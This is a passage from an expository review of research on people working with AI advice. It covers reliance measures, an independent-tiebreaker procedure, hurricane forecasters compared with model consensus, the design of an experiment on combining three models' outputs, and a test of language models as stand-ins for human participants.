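Her reliance loss is 8/18, or 0.44, and her discrimination loss is 14/18, or 0.78. They add up to more than 1 because she did worse than the baseline. Trusting the model more would not help her much by itself, because even if she always followed it, she would be right only four more times than now. To do much better, she has to learn that the model is weak on exports.

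Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants and the AI together did better than either did alone, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but very little of their loss in performance came from this, and most came from following it on the wrong questions.

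In a second reanalysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even an ideal operator could have added very little, so a poor result in this experiment is little evidence about operators in general.

The benchmark depends on what the ideal decision-maker could have known. A benchmark calculated from the correct answers, with every question treated as unique, is too high because the ideal decision-maker would make the right choice every time. Guo and colleagues calculated it this way and also by grouping similar cases, which gives a lower estimate. Their conclusions held with both methods.

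With three models, a researcher could calculate Rₘ for an ideal decision-maker who follows each model as often as the operator did. A bookkeeper who followed the weakest model too often would then have a reliance loss even if she followed the models at the right rate overall.

### Independent judgements and a tiebreaker

If people are poor at telling right advice from wrong, a firm could stop asking them to do it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

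The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets rather than live. The datasets held more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. For each case, the researchers combined the AI's answer with the answers of two people who had judged it without AI, and repeated this for every possible pair. They compared the combined answers with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

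The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. On average, the first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 21 per cent of all cases and wrong in 13 per cent when they disagreed. These are the approximate results for 34 disagreements in every 100 cases:

| | Right when the AI was right (21 cases) | Right when the AI was wrong (13 cases) | Correct out of 34 |
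|---|---|---|---|
| Person who received advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| Independent tiebreaker | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 21 |

(The figures are rounded averages, so they don't reproduce the gain of 4.45 points exactly.)

People who received advice switched to it 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of 0.43, which is weak discrimination, and a criterion of 0.63, which is a strong bias towards keeping their own answer. A tiebreaker has to judge only the case itself, not advice. Tiebreakers were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in most disagreements, so the procedure gained more than it lost.

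The last row of the table is this section's own comparison. When the first person and the AI agree, the procedure gives the AI's answer, so it can differ from the AI in accuracy only when they disagree. In those cases, the tiebreakers were on average right about as often as the AI. The procedure is therefore a better way to involve people than giving them advice, but on these averages it adds almost no accuracy to the AI alone. Results differed between datasets, and Berger and colleagues report that where advised people already outperformed the AI, the procedure outperformed it by more.

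Using a tiebreaker also takes more work. The tiebreaker had to judge 22 per cent of cases for book reviews and 49 per cent for fake hotel reviews. With disagreement in a third of cases, a gain of 4.45 points means about seven extra human judgements for each additional correct answer. A firm could instead spend that time on a second opinion from someone who has seen the AI's advice, and the comparison doesn't show which would help more.

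The procedure's advantage over advice depends on who breaks the tie. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the procedure beat advice by 8 points when the first person was in the weakest third and by 1.9 points when they were in the strongest. When the tiebreaker was in the weakest third, advice was slightly better. A firm should therefore reserve its best people for settling disagreements.

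The procedure can also fail when people know little about the task. Berger and colleagues made 16 further comparisons with people who had received explanations from the AI. The procedure was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all involved fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51 per cent of the time and the tiebreak was little better than chance.

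A real tiebreaker may behave differently from people who judged every case without knowing that anyone had disagreed. With several models, the firm would also have to decide whether to skip the tiebreak when the bookkeeper's answer matches the majority of them or only when it matches all of them.

### Hurricane forecasters and model consensus

Weather forecasting has a much longer record of comparing operators with a rule that combines several models. Every six hours during a tropical storm, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict its position and strongest winds up to five days ahead. They can consult many models as well as consensus forecasts, which a computer makes by averaging several models, either equally or weighted by past performance. After the season, the centre scores the forecasters' official predictions and the models on the same cases.

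Its main measure of skill is

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but no information about the state of the atmosphere. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the average error of official two-day Atlantic forecasts in 2025 as 53.4 nautical miles and their skill, the percentage by which they reduced the baseline's error, as 72 per cent. The baseline's error was therefore about 190 nautical miles. If a consensus forecast had been off by an average of 55 nautical miles, the official forecasts' skill relative to it would have been only 3 per cent.

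Critics have recommended judging forecasters against a model consensus. The centre keeps the simple model as its baseline because that model's errors show how difficult a season was. This makes it useful for comparing years, but it doesn't measure what forecasters add to the models. Record accuracy doesn't measure this either. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) gives record accuracy for official Atlantic track forecasts at every forecast period in 2024. Forecasters with better models could break records without adding any more themselves.

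The centre's direct comparisons of track forecasts are more useful:

| Official forecasts compared with | Atlantic | Eastern North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Main consensus forecasts, 2023–25 | About equal | About equal, slightly worse at a few forecast times |
| Main consensus forecasts, 2025 | Better | Better from 48 to 120 hours |
| Google DeepMind's model, 2025 | Slightly worse from 12 to 72 hours | Worse from 48 to 120 hours |

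Over three years, the forecasters roughly matched the best automatic combinations of models. In 2025 they beat those combinations, but a single new AI model beat both at many forecast times. It was the centre's first season using AI models in live forecasting, and some of the models' forecasts did not always arrive in time. Forecasters also had no long record for judging how much weight to give the new model, so underweighting it may have been reasonable.

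The official track forecasts also changed less from one issue to the next than those of a leading consensus of similar accuracy. That stability helps people planning evacuations, but average error doesn't measure it.

These comparisons show what a user would lose if the centre published the consensus instead of its forecasters' predictions. They lack a score for forecasters working without models, which is also part of the replacement test.

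### Rare cases, extra information and accountability

An average can hide an operator's contribution if she makes it in a few important cases. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) reports on a forum where weather forecasters discussed their future role. Models were improving faster than forecasters' ability to add to them. But participants generally agreed that average errors in temperature and rain forecasts probably hid the human role, and they wanted more attention to difficult and high-impact events. One proposal was for forecasters to work like airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and step in at critical times.

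Hurricane forecasting provides some evidence for this view. Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, accounted for about 10 per cent of Atlantic forecasts in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues examined cases from recent seasons in which rapid intensification occurred or was forecast. Official forecasts had lower errors than the models at nearly every forecast time in the Atlantic, but in the eastern North Pacific they were among the best only up to 36 hours ahead. NOAA, the agency that runs the centre, also credits its forecasters with exceptional warning of Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification before the storm struck Jamaica in 2025.

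In both regions, official forecasts also detected more episodes than the models and had a higher critical success index (correct predictions divided by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms). But these scores cover only storms that intensified rapidly at some point. They leave out false alarms for all other storms, so they favour a forecaster who predicts rapid intensification more readily. The centre would have to include those storms to show that official forecasts are better than the models at telling which storms will intensify rapidly.

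Counting the cost of each error can also reverse the result of a replacement test. In the earlier example, a missed registration cost 450 dollars and a needless one cost 50. At those costs, a bookkeeper who prevents three missed registrations but causes ten needless ones saves the clients 850 dollars, even though the number of correct answers falls by seven.

An operator may also have information that the models lack. If the bookkeeper phones a client and learns that most of its sales were exports, she can correct all three models. The researcher can give the models the same fact and run them again. If they now get the answer right, she contributed by finding the information, which the firm still needs someone to do. If they still get it wrong, she also added judgement. In hurricane forecasting, aircraft measurements help forecasters assess a storm and also improve the models' predictions,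 so some of the extra information reaches both.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep an operator. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert can bear legal and ethical responsibility in a way that an algorithm can't, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. Where a person has to make the decision, using the model alone is not an option, so the useful comparison is between ways of involving people.

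The replacement test can still measure how much accuracy a firm gives up to keep a person accountable for the result. In the earlier experiment with 200 questions, the bookkeeper was right on 153 with the model's advice, while the model alone was right on 160. If a colleague had broken the ties as well as Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers did, the total would have been about 158, and the colleague would have made 60 extra judgements. The firm could then decide whether accountability is worth seven extra wrong answers, or about two extra wrong answers and the colleague's time.

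## Designing one study of reading, weighing and combining

An employer who learns that its bookkeepers add nothing to their models still doesn't know whether they skip outputs, weight them badly or combine them badly. One study can measure all three on the same cases. Suppose a researcher has three models that answer registration questions with yes or no. From a large set of old cases with known answers, the researcher knows that each model is right 75 per cent of the time and that any two are wrong together in about 6 per cent of cases, as often as independent models would be. Because the models are equally accurate, operators have no good reason to prefer one. If they do, its name, position or writing style is probably responsible. (To test whether operators can find the best model, the researcher would have to make one more accurate than the others.)

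### Sixty-four cases in equal cells

Three yes-or-no outputs can form eight patterns. The correct answer can be yes or no for each pattern, which makes 16 cells. Four cases per cell make 64 trials.

In this set any two models agree on exactly half of the cases, so their votes are uncorrelated and a regression can estimate their weights as precisely as 64 trials allow. The benefit is largest for models whose errors overlap a lot. If the three were right 92 per cent of the time with errors correlated at 0.56, much like the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, an ordinary sample would need about five times as many cases for the same precision. Equal cells also supply enough rare cases. All three models are wrong in 8 of the 64, while an ordinary sample of 64 would contain one such case.

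Putting the same number of cases in every cell misrepresents the models' accuracy. Each pattern of model answers occurs as often when the correct answer is yes as when it is no, so each model is right on only half of the cases. An operator who copies one model or follows the majority scores 50 per cent. The raw score therefore reflects only what operators work out from the clients' records.

To estimate how accurate an operator would be in ordinary work, the researcher can reweight the results by how often each kind of case occurs there. Suppose the operator is right on 95 per cent of the cases where all three models are right, 75 per cent where two are, 45 per cent where one is and 20 per cent where none is. Her raw score is 59 per cent. In ordinary work these four kinds of case occur in the ratio 27:27:9:1, and with those weights her accuracy is 78 per cent. This estimate from 64 trials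 is only about as precise as one from 33 ordinary trials, because it depends heavily on the eight cases where all three models are right.

Reweighting can't correct for a change in behaviour. An operator who notices that the models contradict the records in half the cases may stop consulting the models. The researcher therefore also needs a set of cases in which contradictions are as frequent as in normal work, and operators should see this set first.

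### Two practice environments

That set can also serve as practice. Operators answer 64 practice cases and learn the correct answer after each one. Half the operators practise on cases where agreement predicts correctness, and the other half on cases where it doesn't. Everyone then answers the same 64 test cases, split equally across the design's cells, without feedback.

| Models that are right | Practice: agreement predicts correctness | Practice: agreement predicts nothing | Test |
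|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 27 | 25 | 8 |
| Two | 27 | 33 | 24 |
| One | 9 | 3 | 24 |
| None | 1 | 3 | 8 |

In the informative environment, a unanimous answer is right in 27 of 28 cases and a two-to-one majority in 27 of 36. In the uninformative one, the figures are 25 of 28 and 33 of 36, or about 90 per cent for both. In both environments, each model is right in 48 of the 64 cases and any two are wrong together in four, so a researcher who checked only accuracy and pairwise overlap would find no difference between the environments.

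An operator who learned from the informative environment would need much stronger evidence to override a unanimous answer (27 to 1) than a split one (3 to 1). An operator who practised in the uninformative environment should treat the two about equally. If both groups respond to unanimity the same way in the test, they haven't learned the difference. The used-car experiment couldn't test this kind of learning because it gave participants no feedback.

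Sixty-four practice cases are barely enough for operators to learn whether agreement is informative. If agreement were uninformative, a gap in its favour as large as the one in the informative environment would still occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Operators who fail to learn may just need more practice. The researcher can check this by giving some of them twice as many practice cases.

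Real outputs create another problem because cases that all three models get wrong tend to be misleading, and they may mislead people too. The researcher can avoid this by writing the outputs and rotating them across eight groups of operators. Every group sees the same 64 test cases, but each case has a different pattern of outputs in each group, so no pattern is tied to easy or hard cases. If every output includes a one-sentence reason, the researcher needs one reason for yes and one for no from each model for each case, or 384 reasons for the test. The researcher should tell operators afterwards that the outputs were not real.

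The cases have to be short. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* took a median of 17 minutes for 16 cars and the questionnaires, and at that rate 128 cases would take more than two hours. A case with a client record of six figures and a one-page summary of the rules might take 25 seconds, so all 128 would take just under an hour.

### Which records answer which question

To record reading, the researcher can use an information board, which hides each answer and reason until the operator opens it.

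| Question | Method | Data | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did they read? | Hidden outputs | Openings, order and times | Opening takes effort, so people read less |
| How much weight did each model get? | Regression for each person | Answers to the 64 test cases | Few trials per person |
| How did they combine the outputs? | Comparison of rules | Answers to each pattern | Different rules can give the same answers |
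| Did they learn what agreement was worth? | Comparison of the two practice groups | Following of unanimous and split majorities | Too little practice |
| Can they tell right advice from wrong? | First and final answers | Switches | The first answer changes reliance |
| What did they add? | Replacement test | Later practice cases | The models' real cases may differ |

These records have to be analysed together. If three models split two to one, an operator who never opened the minority answer saw only two answers that agreed.

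### Asking for a first answer

Operators who commit to a judgement before seeing advice usually follow the advice less. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's output from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start accepted the finding 71 per cent of the time, and those who diagnosed first accepted it 65 per cent of the time. The second group revised only 5 per cent of the provisional diagnoses that conflicted with the AI.

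That lower reliance did not reflect better judgement. On the findings where radiologists usually agree, those who saw the AI's output at once were right more often when the AI was right (96 against 94 per cent) and less often when it was wrong (62 against 66 per cent).

Answering first also does not protect people from bad advice for long. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI was wrong about one of them. Among people who judged this defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment, their accuracy fell to 43 per cent. The other group scored 34 per cent with the assessment on the screen,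 and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), people were better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Eighty-six people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with an AI that was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs. In one condition they decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They switched to the AI's answer in 59 per cent of the contradictions where it was right and 16 per cent of those where it was wrong. Even so, their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from when they saw the advice from the start. Showing only contradictions also meant that people got no warning when they and the AI made the same mistake.

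Advice can also have less influence when it appears more often. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2023) asked 1,096 crowd workers to predict whether defendants would violate the terms of their release, always collecting a first prediction before showing any advice. On their measure of influence, advice scored 0.32 when it followed every first prediction and 0.77 when it followed a random selection of them. A study that shows three outputs on all 128 cases may therefore understate the influence of models that a bookkeeper consults only occasionally.

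The researcher can ask half of the operators to answer each case before seeing the models' outputs, then compare their final answers with those of the other half. From the first half, the researcher can calculate how often operators switch to right and wrong advice. The other half's answers show how people weight the models when they read the outputs before forming a view. A separate group that works without any models can show how hard each case is.

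### Order, names, feedback and deadlines

Tsuchiya and Baba presented the members of each panel in sequence, so their results can't show whether people would have behaved differently with all the answers on one screen. Presenting outputs in sequence lets the researcher ask for an answer after each one and attribute each change to one model. *First Impressions* (2026) uses this approach with two sources. Participants rate a product from its description, then see either an AI summary or customer reviews, and then see the other, answering the same questions at each stage. Three models can be shown in six orders, and each operator should see all six about equally often. However, each answer is also a commitment, so asking repeatedly may make people more reluctant to change their minds.

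A model's name may change how people feel about it without changing what they do. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label affected neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a person, though the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. To measure the effect of the name alone, the researcher can show all operators the same outputs, using real product names for half of them and calling the models A, B and C for the rest.

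Stated accuracy has a clearer effect. Kokje and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people followed an AI more when they believed it was highly accurate, although its real accuracy never changed. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who relied on a poor lie detector did worse than they could have done unaided, but recovered once they learned how accurate it was. If the researcher tells operators that each model is right 75 per cent of the time, the study measures how they use that figure; otherwise, it also measures how well they learn it.

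People can learn from experience how far to rely on an AI. Kokje and colleagues describe one study in which people who received feedback after each decision came to rely more on an AI that kept proving right, and another in which people adjusted to an AI's accuracy without being told it. An early run of mistakes in practice could therefore put operators off a model for the rest of the session. The researcher should randomise the order of the practice cases and record how accurate each model had looked to each operator by the end of practice. Feedback has to stop before the test, because it would quickly show operators that every model is right only half the time in the test cases.

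Operators with a deadline will probably open fewer outputs, so a change in the weight they give each output might reflect only what they skipped. An experiment on deadlines should therefore record which outputs they read. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) examines how pressure to do well, together with confirmation bias, can increase overreliance. That pressure differs from a deadline, since someone with a lot at stake may have plenty of time to read.

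Testing all these choices at once isn't practical. Five choices with two options each make 32 combinations, so 240 operators would leave seven or eight per combination. The researcher should vary one or two choices and hold the rest constant.

### How many people and how many cases

For a single operator, 64 trials give only a rough estimate of how much each model influences her answers. The researcher can measure this influence as the difference between how often she answers yes when the model answers yes and how often she does when it answers no. The difference is 100 percentage points for a model she always copies and 50 points for each model if she follows the majority. The margin of error is about 25 points either way, which is small enough to distinguish copying one model from following the majority but too large to detect a slight preference for one model.

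The used-car experiment is a useful guide to how many people a comparison between groups needs. It had 240 participants with 16 cases each, which gave it a calculated 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points in accuracy between halves of the sample. The difference had to be 5.9 points for the same chance of detection between two of the four groups of 60. Showing the component assessments had an observed effect of 2.2 points, and reliably detecting an effect that small would have taken about 680 people.

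It is harder to detect whether operators learn how much weight to give agreement between the systems, because the researcher has to measure the difference between unanimous and split cases in each of two groups and then compare the two differences. If the effect of unanimity varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 points, a researcher with two groups of 120 people could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points between the groups. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many people.

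Extra people can't make up for too few cases. If 240 people judge the same car, they don't provide 240 independent pieces of evidence, because a misleading photograph can affect all of them. The analysis should therefore include random effects for both people and cases, which treat the people and cases in the study as samples from larger populations. In the used-car experiment, the random effect for cases had a standard deviation of 0.93 in log odds. If people are right about 64 per cent of the time on a typical listing, they would be right about 82 per cent of the time on a listing one standard deviation easier and about 41 per cent on one that much harder.

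The corresponding standard deviation for people was almost zero, but people may still have used the advice differently. Someone who follows it too much can be as accurate as someone who follows it too little. This is bound to happen in the 64 test cases, because copying any model scores 50 per cent. The researcher should therefore let each model's weight vary between people, not only their average accuracy.

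Before collecting data, the researcher should preregister the study, which means publicly recording the main comparison, the rules for excluding people and the treatment of unopened outputs. With so many records, a surprising pattern will almost certainly appear by chance. Fogliato and colleagues, for instance, found that early AI output had most of its effect on findings that were not critical to the animal's health. They disclosed that they planned this analysis only after seeing the results, so the pattern is a hypothesis for another study to test.

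### Crowd workers and professionals

Crowd workers are the practical choice for a study with several hundred participants, but they lack a bookkeeper's knowledge and habits. Fogliato and colleagues point out that experts may have ingrained ways of working and be reluctant to use AI advice. Agudo and colleagues justified using members of the public by citing earlier work that found no difference between laypeople and professionals in decisions about justice. Whether crowd workers can stand in for professionals probably depends on how much professional knowledge the task requires.

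Professionals can follow bad advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct to establish the system's credibility, which probably made the later errors more persuasive.

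In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings, compared with 63 per cent without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63 per cent of readings with or without the AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to establish that experienced readers are immune to this bias.

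A researcher who can recruit only 20 bookkeepers shouldn't split them between the practice environments, because two groups of ten could reliably reveal only a difference of more than 20 points. It would be better to give all 20 the same practice and compare their weights with those of several hundred crowd workers on the same cases. The researcher should also report the bookkeepers' years of experience, since the two radiology studies suggest that experience matters within a profession.

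### Language models as participants

If language models behaved like human participants, a researcher could test hundreds of versions of the study in an afternoon. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether they do by comparing them with results from an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the full answer or look the question up. The published results give 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of certainty.

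Wang and Hu gave the same printed questions to several openly available models. In one test, they calculated the probability that each of four models would choose to rely on the answer. Mistral Small came closest to the human rates but was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. It was off by 8.3 points on the differences between subjects, which was worse than assuming no differences at all. They estimated that this assumption would be off by 4.6 points, and that a repeat of the experiment with another 50 people would be off by about 3.5.

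Some models ranked the 15 conditions in nearly the right order. Qwen 72B's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.87, although its rates were off by 31 points on average. But much of the ranking is easy to predict, since people relied on at least 83 per cent of the confident answers and at most 15 per cent of the doubtful ones. Giving the simulated participants varied personalities didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, it reduced another model's average error from 38 to 20 points but raised its error on the differences between subjects from 10 to 17.

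The test covers one experiment with few participants, and Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which expression of certainty went with which question. They did not test any of the leading commercial models, which might do better. They also say that AI agents helped substantially with the experiments and the paper, which is another reason to repeat the test independently.

Simulated participants are even harder to justify in a study of several AI advisers. A language model that plays the bookkeeper may make the same errors as the advisers, so it would tend to agree with them for reasons that don't apply to her. Before the study begins, though, the model can click through all 128 cases to test whether the software records every opening and answer correctly.
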